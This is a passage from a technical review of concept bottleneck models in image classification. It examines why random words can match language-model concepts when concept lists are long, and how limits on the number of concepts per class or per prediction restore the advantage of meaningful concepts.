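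| CUB, 32 | 60.27 | 60.41 | 47.46 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 34.77 | 33.80 | 33.79 |
| CIFAR-100, 16 | 52.24 | 51.01 | 51.26 |
| CIFAR-100, 32 | 66.30 | 65.61 | 67.06 |

The two GPT-3 pools differ by at most 1.23 points, but the ImageNet pool is a much weaker control than random words. ImageNet includes many birds, so its pool contains plenty of phrases about plumage and bills, and the search uses labels to find them. The result shows that GPT-3's concepts don't need to be generated for the particular species being classified, but they may still need to be about birds.

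ChatGPT's pool for CUB is worse by 12.81 points with 32 concepts. Yan and colleagues built it by combining colours with shapes of body parts, which gave 440 phrases such as "red round wings" and "orange round wings". These phrases are close in meaning, so 32 of them probably overlap more than 32 of GPT-3's. For CIFAR-100, they instead asked ChatGPT about groups of classes, and the resulting pool does as well as the others.

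They also changed the question they asked GPT-3. With eight concepts on CUB, asking for "useful", "helpful" or "distinctive" features gave accuracies between 30.38% and 32.71%. Asking for useless features gave 19.64%, and asking for random features that distinguish birds gave 5.85%. The question about random features didn't mention individual species, so it differs from the others in more than the word "random". Still, accuracy varied far more across these questions than between texts in the long lists, which fits the finding that content matters most when there are few concepts.

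More recent work uses lists that are deliberately off-topic. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes one list from Wikipedia's article on Roman law, with words such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio", and makes another from random letters. One of its measures is the entropy of an image's 100 highest concept scores, which is lower when a few concepts stand out. If all 100 scores were equal, it would be about 4.61. These are the values for CLIP:

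| Concept list | 100 ImageNet classes | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 4.479 | 4.456 | 4.482 |
| Roman law | 4.480 | 4.422 | 4.472 |
| Random letters | 4.555 | 4.542 | 4.557 |

CLIP's figures don't support the paper's claim that relevant and irrelevant lists are clearly separated across all models. Words about Roman law score the same as GPT-written concepts on ImageNet and slightly better than the annotators' own attributes on CUB. SAIL, another model that matches images with text, does separate them, scoring 3.660 for relevant concepts on the ImageNet classes and 4.504 for Roman law. The measure doesn't show whether scores differ between classes, so it doesn't predict accuracy. The CLIP results do suggest that a user could not tell from CLIP's scores alone that a list has nothing to do with the images.

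### The length of the list

Yan and colleagues matched the number of concepts, but published bottlenecks vary widely in how many they use. In *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue that adding concepts stops being useful once there are as many independent ones as embedding dimensions, because the final layer can then undo the concept scoring and recover the image vector. In theory, as few as eight yes-or-no concepts would be enough to distinguish 200 classes. They recommend a number between these limits.

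The paper that introduced Res-CBM compared real concept lists of different lengths but did not test random words. It used CLIP's ResNet50 model, whose vectors have 1,024 dimensions. PCBM (post-hoc concept bottleneck model) gets its concepts from ConceptNet, a database of relations between words. The figures are for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Number of concepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 175 | 80.44 |
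| PCBM | 383 | 80.74 |
| PCBM | 1,058 | 82.08 |
| LaBo | 100 | 84.89 |
| LaBo | 200 | 86.69 |
| LaBo | 300 | 87.52 |
| Label-free CBM | 143 | 86.77 |
| Res-CBM | 247 | 88.03 |
| Linear probe | none | 88.58 |

Longer concept lists give higher accuracy within each method, but list length predicts accuracy poorly across methods. PCBM uses 1,058 concepts, more than the image vector has dimensions, yet it scores 6.50 points below the linear probe. On CIFAR-100, with 1,175 concepts, it scores 15.45 points below. These gaps suggest that a sufficiently long list does not always preserve the image vector in a usable form.

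There are two likely reasons why it didn't. ConceptNet returns words related to the same few classes, so many of them may be near-synonyms. Shang and colleagues also penalise complexity in the final layer, which would discourage the large weights that near-synonyms require. Yan and colleagues trained their final layer without such a penalty. Random words at the same lengths would be a useful control, since they might well beat ConceptNet's related words.

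Shang and colleagues' own method, Res-CBM, adds vectors that start out random and have no text attached, then trains them to supply what the existing concepts miss. When they added such vectors to Label-free CBM on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose until there were about 15 vectors. These vectors are trained with labels, so they aren't equivalent to random words, but they show that a direction can be useful to the classifier before anyone has named it.

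Res-CBM then moves each vector towards real words. If this pull is weak, the closest word is a poor match and accuracy falls. Shang and colleagues compare this to choosing words at random. Only ten vectors need names on CIFAR-10, so a badly chosen word has more effect than it would among hundreds.

### Common English words against a language model's list

General word lists can outperform a language model's concepts. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) compared the two on ImageNet. Its general list is the 20,000 most common English words, minus class names, synonyms and names of broader categories. These words weren't chosen to fit any particular image, but they aren't nonsense, and many name visible things.

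The method differs from the other bottlenecks because it needs neither CLIP nor a trained final layer. It starts from an ordinary image classifier and trains a small network to map the classifier's image features into the space of a text encoder. The weight between a concept and a class is the similarity of their two texts. In the notation used for bottlenecks earlier, with $v$ as the mapped image vector, the score of class $c$ is

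$$s_c = v^\top (T^\top T)\, t_c$$

where the rows of $T$ are the concept vectors and $t_c$ is the text vector of the class name. Without a bottleneck, the score would be $v^\top t_c$. The next table gives accuracy for four classifiers.

| Classifier | No bottleneck | Common words | Language-model list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinv2-Base | 83.72 | 82.60 | 80.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 83.88 | 82.80 | 80.24 |
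| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 87.34 | 86.40 | 84.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.70 | 79.30 | 76.37 |

Common words score 2.26 to 2.93 points higher than the language model's list. Compared with no bottleneck, common words lower the score by about one point, and the language model's list lowers it by three to four.

The common-word list may simply be longer than the language-model list. Sammani and colleagues don't give the size of the language-model list, but elsewhere in the paper they use the one from Label-free CBM, which has 4,505 concepts for ImageNet by Oikarinen and colleagues' count. If it is the same list, the common-word list is about four times as long. Both lists would then have far more entries than the text encoder's 384 dimensions.

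The length of the concept list has no effect by itself in this method. Repeating every concept five times would multiply $T^\top T$, and therefore all class scores, by five without changing any prediction. Performance depends on how evenly the concepts cover the different directions. If they covered every direction equally, $T^\top T$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the classifier would perform as if it had no bottleneck. A longer list helps only if the extra words make the coverage more even, which is plausible for a broad vocabulary. Drawing 4,505 words at random from the common ones would separate the two effects.

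Sammani and colleagues instead attribute the difference to spurious correlations and hallucinated associations in language-model lists. This explanation doesn't fit their method well, because the formula ignores which class the language model wrote a concept for. A false association between a concept and a class therefore can't mislead the classifier directly. Uneven coverage seems a more likely cause, since a language model that describes 1,000 objects will repeat many features.

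The more accurate list doesn't always give better explanations. With common words, the top concepts for "drake", the duck, include "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the name with the musician. The top concepts for "African grey", a parrot, include "Tanzania" and "purple". Sammani and colleagues estimate that such words contribute only about 0.01% of the prediction score, and they found the problem much less severe with Label-free CBM's concepts.

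## Why enough random directions preserve the image information

When the list is long, random words can perform almost as well as GPT-3's concepts, because texts that point in enough different directions give scores that keep all the information in the image vector, whatever the texts mean.

### Exact recovery

An image with vector $v$ has the concept scores $s = Tv$, where the $k$ rows of $T$ are the text vectors. The final layer gives class $c$ one weight per concept, collected in a vector $w_c$, and a constant $b_c$. The score of the class is then

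$$w_c \cdot s + b_c = w_c \cdot (Tv) + b_c = (T^\top w_c) \cdot v + b_c$$

The vector $u_c = T^\top w_c$ is the sum of the text vectors, each multiplied by its weight in $w_c$. The whole bottleneck is therefore a linear classifier on the image vector, with weights $u_c$.

Suppose the text vectors span all $d$ dimensions, which means that every vector of $d$ numbers is a weighted sum of them. Then the final layer can produce any $u_c$ at all. One suitable choice of weights is

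$$w_c = T(T^\top T)^{-1} u_c$$

Multiplying this by $T^\top$ gives back $u_c$. The inverse exists exactly when the text vectors span all $d$ dimensions, which takes at least $d$ of them. Every linear probe then has an exact counterpart that uses only the concept scores. (If the list is longer than $d$, it has infinitely many.)

If the text vectors don't span the space, the classifier can't use any part of the image vector that is at right angles to all of them. Training can't fix this, because the scores contain no information about that part.

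The toy bottleneck in the first section, with red plumage, long bill and webbed feet, shows how the conversion works. The weighted sum of its text vectors is $u = (-1, 2)$ for cardinal and $u = (2.8, -1.6)$ for pelican. Two of Yan and colleagues' random phrases, with invented vectors, can replace the three concepts. The scores below are for a new photograph with $v = (0.8, 0.6)$.

| Concept | Text vector | Score | Weight for cardinal | Weight for pelican |
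|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy champagne | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 2.5 | −2 |
| allied whose acrobat | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −2.5 | 4 |

The cardinal scores 2.5 × 0.96 − 2.5 × 0.80 = 0.40, and the pelican scores −2 × 0.96 + 4 × 0.80 = 1.28. The original concepts give the same scores, 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the cardinal and −1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.28 = 1.28 for the pelican. The two bottlenecks agree on every other image too, because their weights on the image vector are identical. Only the explanation differs, because the main reason for "pelican" is now "allied whose acrobat", which contributes 3.2.

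### Linear independence is enough

Exact recovery from $d$ texts only requires the text vectors to be linearly independent, which means that none is a weighted sum of the others. Yan and colleagues conjecture that random text vectors are nearly orthogonal, or at right angles to each other, but this is more than recovery requires. The two phrases in the example have a cosine similarity of 0.6, far from a right angle, and the recovery is still exact. Orthogonal vectors of length 1 would simplify the calculation, because $T^\top T$ would be the identity matrix and the weights would be $Tu_c$.

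The conjecture also has little support. Yan and colleagues cite *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?* (Wang, Dong and Shang, 2021), which studied language models such as BERT and did not test CLIP. Its main finding suggests the opposite. These models' word vectors share a strong common direction, so their average lines up almost perfectly with the direction in which they vary most. For BERT, the dot product averaged 0.110 between two different vectors and 0.286 between a vector and itself, which corresponds to a typical cosine similarity of about 0.38.

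Wang and colleagues found that BERT's individual coordinates are almost uncorrelated with each other, but this doesn't make the vectors of two words orthogonal.

Linear independence is a much weaker requirement, and $d$ vectors usually meet it unless some special relation connects them. *DEFTS* provides a check with meaningful texts, the prompts for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. These prompts span all 768 dimensions of ViT-L/14, so projecting the images onto that span changed accuracy by 0.0 points in every test. The same check on random phrases would take only one matrix calculation.

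Even 512 near-synonyms could be linearly independent, and in theory they would then preserve the image vector too. But they did worse than random words, which shows that training won't necessarily achieve exact recovery even when it is mathematically possible.

### How clustered text vectors affect training

CLIP's text vectors are far from orthogonal. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.51 between the vectors of 5,000 image captions, with a minimum of 0.01. For random directions in 512 dimensions, the average would be 0 and most pairs would fall between −0.05 and 0.05.

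Liang and colleagues call this clustering the cone effect. It also appears in networks with random weights, so it doesn't come only from the training data. An ordinary image classifier they tested had an average similarity of 0.56, and they calculate that a cone with this average covers less than $1/2^{512}$ of the surface of a 512-dimensional sphere. Even a cone this narrow contains 512 linearly independent vectors.

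Other measurements broadly agree. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024), Levi and Gilboa examined ViT-B/32's vectors before CLIP scales them to length 1. The average text vector was 1.03 times as long as the typical spread around it, which implies a cosine similarity of about 0.51 between texts. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports a lower average of around 0.3, both for pairs of captions and for pairs of images. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) argues that the cone should be narrower still for medical data, which are more alike than everyday photographs.

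All of these figures come from captions or images. Random phrases could cluster more or less tightly than captions do, but they probably show much of the same effect because they pass through the same text encoder.

Clustered vectors, like those of near-synonyms, lead to larger weights in the final layer. If "allied whose acrobat" had the vector (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), its similarity to "boy champagne" would rise from 0.6 to 0.96. The two vectors would still be linearly independent, but the cardinal's weights would change from 2.5 and −2.5 to about 7.9 and −7.1. The classifier would then rely on a small difference between two nearly equal scores, and a rounding error in either could have three times the effect.

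If every pair of 512 texts had a similarity of 0.51, moving the image vector along the direction the texts all share would change the scores about 23 times as much as an equal move in any direction perpendicular to it. This is a fairly mild problem because it affects only one direction, and subtracting the average text vector from every text vector largely removes it. In the SpLiCE paper's measurements, the subtraction brought the average similarity to zero.

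The differences that remain after this subtraction are also spread unevenly across dimensions. In *DEFTS*, 95% of the variance of the ImageNet prompts around their average lies in 241 of ViT-B/32's 512 dimensions. The other 271 hold the remaining 5%, so each has on average about one twentieth as much variance as each of the first 241. For ViT-L/14, 289 of 768 dimensions hold 95%. The final layer can still use image information from the weakly covered dimensions, but it needs larger weights.

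A penalty on large weights therefore changes which classifiers the bottleneck will learn. Ridge regularisation, a common penalty, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss. The smallest sum that produces a given $u_c$ is

$$\lVert w_c \rVert^2 = u_c^\top (T^\top T)^{-1} u_c$$

This value is high when $u_c$ points in a direction that the texts hardly cover. In the example, making the phrases more similar raises the cardinal's value from 12.5 to 112.8. Ridge training would then shrink the cardinal's weights further and lose some accuracy, even though a perfect solution exists. So two lists that both span the space can give different accuracies after regularised training.

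Stopping training early has a similar effect, because gradient descent takes longest to learn the directions that the scores cover least. Yan and colleagues used early stopping but allowed up to 5,000 passes through the training data, which gave the classifier more time to learn these directions. Slow learning could still explain part of the small gap between their 512-concept bottlenecks and the classifier trained on the image vectors.

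### Fewer random concepts than dimensions

With fewer than $d$ concepts, exact recovery of every classifier is impossible. Theorem 4.1 of *VLG-CBM* limits how much a bottleneck with random concepts loses on average. It makes these assumptions:

- The concept layer is linear, and each of its $k \times d$ numbers is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution.
- The final layer is linear too, and it makes the best possible use of whichever concepts the draw produced.
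- The image vectors vary at least a little in every direction. The theorem needs no further assumption about the shape of their distribution.

Take any linear classifier score $w \cdot v + b$ on the image vector, and let $E(k)$ be the average squared error when the bottleneck tries to reproduce it. The average is over images and over draws of the random concepts. Then

$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 & \text{if } k < d \\ 0 & \text{if } k \ge d \end{cases}$$

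Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the image vectors in the direction where they vary most. For a classifier with several classes, the errors in the class scores add up.

The proof for $k < d$ works by asking how much of $w$ lies outside the directions that the concepts cover:

1. The final layer's constant can remove any average error, so only the variance of the error matters.
2. If the bottleneck's weights on the image vector are $u$, that variance is at most $\lambda_{\max}\lVert w - u \rVert^2$.
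3. The bottleneck can choose any $u$ in the $k$-dimensional subspace that the concept vectors span. The best choice is the projection of $w$ onto this subspace, and what remains is the part of $w$ at right angles to it.
4. Normal random vectors favour no direction, so the subspace is equally likely to point any way. Rotating the subspace at random is equivalent to fixing it as the first $k$ coordinates and rotating $w$ at random.
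5. After a random rotation, each of the $d$ coordinates of $w$ has the same expected square, $\lVert w \rVert^2 / d$. The subspace misses $d - k$ of them, which leaves $(1 - k/d)\lVert w \rVert^2$.

When $k \ge d$, random normal vectors span all $d$ dimensions with probability 1, and the exact recovery formula applies.

The lengths of the concept vectors don't affect this argument, because a longer or shorter vector still points the same way. The theorem therefore also covers random vectors of length 1, the length that CLIP gives its text vectors.

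For ViT-B/32, with $d = 512$, the factor $1 - k/d$ falls linearly as concepts are added, from 87.5% at 64 concepts to 50% at 256 and zero at 512. The accuracy of random words on CUB changes unevenly, dropping only slightly from 512 concepts to 256 and then steeply by 64.

### Why 256 random words do better than the bound

The upper bound is loose when image vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, because it uses the largest variance, $\lambda_{\max}$, for every direction.

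Chopin and Dahyot (2024), in *Performance of Gaussian Mixture Model Classifiers on Embedded Feature Spaces*, measured this unevenness for a CLIP model with 768 dimensions. On ImageNet, 221 directions accounted for 80% of the variance, and discarding the other 547 did not reduce accuracy. One of their classifiers scored 81.4% with the 221 directions and 80.1% with all 768, while a simpler one scored 76.9% with the 221 and 71.6% with all 768. When they trained a linear layer to choose the directions instead, accuracy was 82.6% with 128 directions and 83.7% with 768.

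Chopin and Dahyot chose these directions using the images, whereas random phrases can point in any direction. But uneven variance also helps random phrases, because the final layer can learn which part of a score is likely to matter. Suppose image vectors vary independently along two axes, the classifier depends only on the first, and the only concept has the vector (0.6, 0.8). If both axes have variance 1, the best estimate from the concept score leaves 64% of the variance of the classifier's output unexplained. If the second axis has variance 0.01, the estimate leaves only 1.7% unexplained, because the second axis hardly affects the score.

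A classifier that depended only on the second axis, however, would lose 98% of its variance. A short list of random concepts therefore preserves the main differences between images much better than the subtle ones. This may be why 64 random words are too few to distinguish 200 bird species, many of which look alike.

If image vectors varied along only $r$ directions, $r$ random concepts would generally be enough to recover them exactly, however large $d$ was. The 221 directions are 29% of 768. The same share of 512 would be about 150, which is between 64 and 256, the range where accuracy on CUB drops sharply. The comparison is rough because it applies figures for ImageNet and a different CLIP model to photographs of birds.

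Classification also doesn't require accurate scores, as long as the correct class scores highest. In the first section's example, the cardinal scored 1.0 and the pelican 0.4. The cardinal's score could fall by 0.29 and the pelican's rise by 0.29 without changing the prediction. An error that raises all the class scores equally doesn't change it either.

Finally, the theorem concerns how closely a bottleneck can approximate one particular classifier, but training only has to find one that works. Several directions may carry similar information about a class. If the concepts miss some of them, the trained classifier can use the others, even though its weights will be very different from those of the original linear probe.

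*DEFTS* shows that a few well-chosen directions can be enough for classification. The prompts for the 37 breeds in Oxford Pets span at most 37 of ViT-L/14's 768 dimensions. A classifier that assigned each image to the class with the nearest average training image was more accurate in this subspace than in the full space, by 36.3 percentage points with one training image per breed and by 4.0 with 16. On EuroSAT, whose ten prompts span at most ten dimensions, it was 6.5 points less accurate in the subspace with 16 images per class. These prompts contain the class names, so we can't infer from these results how 37 random phrases would do.

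### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

The theorem concerns a single classifier, but random projections also roughly preserve the distances between images. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved the basic result in 1984. For any $n$ points and any tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, a suitable random projection onto

$$k \ge \frac{4 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}$$

directions can, after a common rescaling, keep every squared distance between two points within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. (This is a later, more explicit version of the lemma.)

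The number of directions needed to approximately preserve distances depends on the number of images but not on $d$, whereas the number needed for exact recovery grows in proportion to $d$. If images of two classes form separate groups, they should therefore stay separate in the concept scores even when $k$ is well below $d$. The lemma doesn't assume a linear classifier, so it also applies to methods that compare images by distance.

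However, the guarantee is weak at the sizes used in this field. For CUB's 11,788 images, it requires 450 directions to keep every squared distance within 50% of its original value, and about 2,160 to keep every one within 20%, which is more than four times the number of dimensions in ViT-B/32's embeddings.

The lemma requires so many directions because its error bound must hold for even the worst of about 69 million pairs. The error for a typical pair is much smaller. With $k$ directions drawn from a normal distribution, the standard error of a squared distance is $\sqrt{2/k}$ times its true value, which is 18% for 64 directions and 9% for 256. An 18% error would seldom lead a classifier to confuse a pelican with a cardinal, but it could hide the difference between two similar warblers.

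### What the theorem does not cover

CLIP's text vectors for real phrases differ from normally distributed random vectors. They cluster, they vary more in some directions than in others, and Levi and Gilboa found strong correlations between their coordinates. Exact recovery still works as long as the texts span the space, but the proof of the bound for $k < d$ needs every direction to be equally likely.

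Real phrases could do better or worse than the bound. They would do better if texts varied mostly in the directions that distinguish the images, which is plausible because CLIP's image and text encoders were trained together. But the encoders' outputs also differ systematically. Levi and Gilboa separated images from captions perfectly using only two of the 512 coordinates, so texts may vary in different directions from images. Comparing random phrases with random normal vectors, at the same $k$ and with the same final layer, would show which effect is larger.

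The theorem also requires the bottleneck to be linear from the image vector to the class scores, and some designs are not:

- Binary concepts replace each score with yes or no. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 would turn scores of 0.96 and 1.0 for "boy champagne" into the same "yes", and no final layer could recover the difference.
- Nonlinear concept layers, such as a small neural network that predicts the concepts, can distort or discard information in ways that a linear final layer cannot undo.
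- Sparse final layers can use only a few concepts per class. The formula for exact recovery usually gives every concept a non-zero weight, so a limit on the number of weights rules it out.

Random concepts can preserve image information even in designs the theorem doesn't cover. For example, if each random direction gives only a yes or no, depending on the sign of its score, the share of answers that differ between two images is on average proportional to the angle between their vectors. Several hundred such answers still give a fair estimate of how similar the two images are, and a classifier could use them. The theorem also still applies to a linear bottleneck if each score is rescaled to a standard mean and variance, as *VLG-CBM* does before training the final layer, because the final layer's weights and constant can offset the rescaling.

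### Long lists of meaningful concepts

The algebra for exact recovery does not require the concepts to be random, so it also applies to a language model's list that spans the image space. If LaBo's 10,000 phrases for CUB span that space, its final layer can represent every linear probe, and so can the same layer with 10,000 random phrases.

High accuracy with such a list is therefore weak evidence that the concept names matter. It mainly shows that the image vectors contain enough information to separate the classes and that training extracted it. An equally long list of random words, used with the same regularisation, is the baseline that the named concepts have to beat.

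The exact-recovery argument covers only what a bottleneck can represent, not how many labelled images it needs for training. A linear probe can represent any classifier that a linear bottleneck can, so LaBo's lead over the linear probe with one training image per class must come from how it learns. The lead probably comes from LaBo's starting weights, which link phrases to classes before training. Repeating the one-image test with random phrases assigned to classes would show how much of the lead depends on the phrases' meaning.

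## Limiting the number of concepts so that random words fail

Random words work in a long list because their scores preserve most of the image vector. With a short list, a classifier should lose accuracy if it uses random words but keep most of it if it uses well-chosen concepts. That difference would be evidence that the chosen concepts matter. Researchers have limited the length of the whole list, the number of concepts each class may use, and the number available at each step of a decision.

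### A shorter list for all classes

Yan and colleagues looked for a few dozen attributes that could replace the thousands GPT-3 had written. There are too many possible subsets to test, so their search first finds useful directions and then looks for phrases that lie close to them:

1. Create $K$ vectors of $d$ numbers each, with no text attached. Train them on labelled images, together with a classification layer, so that an image's scores on the $K$ vectors predict its class.
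2. During this training, penalise vectors that stray from the region where text vectors lie.
3. Go through the trained vectors one by one and replace each with the attribute whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to it, skipping attributes already taken.
4. Discard the trained vectors and train a new linear layer on CLIP's scores for the $K$ attributes.

The penalty in step 2 is the Mahalanobis distance,

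$$D(e) = \sqrt{(e - \mu)^\top S^{-1} (e - \mu)}$$

where $e$ is a trained vector, and $\mu$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance of the text vectors. It measures distance in standard deviations, so a step in a direction where texts hardly vary costs more than an equal step where they vary a lot. Without the penalty, a trained vector can end up far from every phrase, and step 3 then loses much of what it learned.

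With 32 attributes for the 200 bird species in CUB, this method reached 60.27% accuracy. That is about seven points lower than with 512 GPT-3 concepts, and close to the 60.93% that Yan and colleagues measured for LaBo with 200 concepts. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy to 55.88% with 32 attributes, but raised it slightly with 8 or 16.

Much of the accuracy comes from the search. Drawing 32 attributes uniformly at random from the same GPT-3 pool gave 40.58%, and taking the 32 with the highest average similarity to the images gave only 18.00%. Choosing attributes near the centres of clusters of text vectors gave 32.76%, so variety alone isn't enough either.

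On these 200 similar bird classes, the accuracy of random words had already dropped sharply by 64 concepts. But how short the list must be depends on the task, and the same limit has little effect on CIFAR-10, which has only ten very different classes. In *Concept Flow Models*, an ordinary bottleneck with random dictionary phrases reached 84.01% on CIFAR-10 with 32 phrases and 89.78% with 64, compared with 94.59% for a linear probe.

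### Fewer concepts per class

A short list can also leave out concepts that only a few classes need. *VLG-CBM* therefore proposes limiting how many concepts each class uses, while the list as a whole can stay long. Its measure is the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class in the final layer:

$$\text{NEC}(W) = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{W_{ij} \neq 0\}$$

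Here $C$ is the number of classes, $k$ is the number of concepts, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the weight is not zero and 0 if it is. The toy bottleneck from the first section has these weights:

| Class | Red plumage | Long bill | Webbed feet | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Pelican | −1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Its NEC is (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5. Setting the pelican's weight for webbed feet to zero would lower it to 2.

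To reach a chosen NEC, *VLG-CBM* trains the final layer with 50 strengths of a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero. It keeps the version whose NEC is closest to the target, then removes the smallest weights until the NEC matches the target. Because NEC is an average, some classes can use more concepts than the target. In models with an NEC of 5 for CUB and Places365, most classes use about five concepts and a few use more.

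The next table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5 with CLIP's ResNet50 model. The random concepts are vectors of normally distributed numbers, not words. There are 1,024 of them for each CIFAR dataset, 512 for CUB and 4,096 for ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 67.55 | 29.52 | 25.37 | 18.04 |
| Yan and colleagues | 53.72 | 14.64 | 3.63 | 3.77 |
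| LaBo | 78.69 | 44.82 | 41.97 | 24.27 |
| Label-free CBM | 84.05 | 56.52 | 31.35 | 52.88 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55 | 65.73 | 60.38 | 59.74 |

Random vectors come close to the best possible accuracy with enough concepts per class, as Theorem 4.1 predicts, but their accuracy falls quickly as NEC falls. On CUB, they average 40.13% over six NEC levels from 5 to 30, but only 25.37% at NEC 5. On ImageNet, they average 39.63% over the six levels and 18.04% at NEC 5. VLG-CBM loses much less accuracy, and its average over the same levels is 66.03% on CUB and 88.63% on CIFAR-10.

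Yan and colleagues' method does worse than random vectors on all four datasets, but this is weak evidence about the quality of its concepts. Its final layer gives every class a weight for every concept, so an NEC of 5 limits it to five concepts for the entire dataset. The random baseline can use a different five for each class, so with 200 species it can have up to 1,000 non-zero weights, enough to use all 512 random vectors. The method's 3.63% on CUB may also be too low, since Yan and colleagues reported 12.98% with only four concepts, using ViT-B/32.

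An NEC of 5 doesn't always make random concepts fail. *VLG-CBM* repeated the comparison with encoders other than CLIP. For CUB, it used a ResNet-18 already trained to recognise the birds.

| Method at NEC = 5 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 68.91 | 17.57 | 41.49 |
| Label-free CBM | 53.51 | 37.65 | 60.30 |
| VLG-CBM | 75.79 | 41.92 | 73.15 |

On CUB, random vectors beat Label-free CBM's named concepts by 15.40 points and come within eight points of the original network, which is about 76.7% accurate. A network trained on the birds probably places photographs of the same species close together and far from other species, so a few arbitrary directions are enough to tell many species apart. The random layer also had 512 directions to choose from, while Label-free CBM usually has just over 200 concepts on this dataset. Whether a given NEC is strict enough therefore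 depends on the encoder, and checking it requires a random baseline with the same encoder.

A low NEC also has the practical advantage of making a short explanation nearly complete. *VLG-CBM* kept only the five largest weights for each class on CUB, which changed 49.21% of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81.40% of LaBo's, but only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's own. The change for VLG-CBM was almost certain to be small, since the model already had about five weights per class. In the other two models, many more concepts contribute, so a list of the top five can be misleading.

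### Choosing from a large pool

NEC limits how many concepts each class uses, but not the size of the pool they are selected from. A larger pool makes it more likely that some random concepts happen to point in a useful direction.

A rough estimate shows the size of this effect. Suppose that $N$ random directions are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, and that a class needs one particular direction. The highest cosine similarity between that direction and any in the pool is approximately

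$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}$$

Among 10,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match to the direction needed for the class has a cosine similarity of about 0.2, so it covers roughly 4% of that direction's squared length. A single random direction covers 1/512 on average, or 0.2%.

By a similar estimate, the best five of the 10,000 random directions together cover about 13% of what the class needs, compared with 8% for the best five of 512 and 1% for five picked without comparing them. Choosing the best directions helps a lot, and more than enlarging the pool from 512 to 10,000 does, but even the best five miss most of what the class needs.

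Actual text and image vectors are not spread evenly. Text vectors cluster, so they provide fewer distinct directions than their number suggests, which would make the best match worse. But image vectors vary mainly along a fraction of the dimensions. If only 150 dimensions mattered, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.35 within them and cover 12%. The final layer also doesn't need to match one exact direction.

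A fair random baseline should be chosen from a pool as large as the one for the real concepts, using the same procedure. The CUB comparisons don't meet this standard, since LaBo's default list for the dataset has 10,000 concepts, while the random layer has 512.

### Trained concept layers

Limiting the number of concepts does not limit how much information each one carries. In the simplest bottleneck, the text encoder fixes what each concept measures. VLG-CBM instead trains its concept layer, which can put class information into a concept regardless of its name.

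VLG-CBM labels its training images with Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches an image for whatever a text describes. For a photograph of a cardinal, the detector looks only for the concepts that a language model wrote for cardinals. VLG-CBM labels a concept as present if the detector finds it with a confidence above 0.15, and as absent otherwise. A concept written only for cardinals is never labelled as present in a photograph of another bird, so training the concept layer to predict such a concept is almost the same as training it to recognise cardinals.

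De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, tested this on CUB by replacing every concept with a random phrase such as "bird pizza". They left the rest of VLG-CBM unchanged, including the assignment of concepts to classes. With only one or two concepts per prediction, the random phrases gave accuracy close to the original network's, and real concepts did no better.

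This result changes how to interpret VLG-CBM's 35-point lead over random vectors on CUB with CLIP. The random vectors came from an untrained layer, whereas VLG-CBM's layer had learned from labels that depend on the class, so the two differed in training as well as in names. When De Santis and colleagues changed only the names, the advantage disappeared. There was already a hint of the problem in VLG-CBM's results with the bird-trained network. A real limit on information should reduce accuracy somewhat, but accuracy was 75.79% at an NEC of 5, almost the same as the 75.82% average for NECs up to 30.

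De Santis and colleagues then ran the detector for every concept on every image. Accuracy fell substantially for both real concepts and random words, and it again depended on how many concepts the classifier used. With few concepts per prediction, real concepts gave slightly higher accuracy than random words.

These experiments measured the number of contributing concepts (NCC) instead of NEC. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score times its weight. For each image and class, NCC counts the fewest concepts that make up at least 95% of the total contribution, and it averages these counts over all images and classes. In the toy bottleneck, the contributions for the first section's image are 1.6, 0.6 and 0 for the cardinal, and 0.8, 1.2 and 0 for the pelican. Both classes need two concepts to reach 95%, so NCC is 2 for this image, although NEC is 2.5.

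NCC was introduced because a fixed NEC is very restrictive for a dataset with few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in total, even if the images within a class look very different from each other. But NCC removes this cap, so the classifier can choose from more concepts while still appearing to use only a few at a time.

De Santis and colleagues' own method, M-CBM, takes its concepts from the image network. It splits the network's vectors into many units, only a few of which are active for any image, and uses GPT-4.1 to name each unit and label example images for it. On CUB, M-CBM reached 73.70% at an NCC of 5, compared with 69.12% for the version of VLG-CBM that checks every image for every concept. Real concepts clearly beat random words at an NCC of 3 to 5 but performed similarly from about 10 upwards, so the limit works only when it is quite strict.

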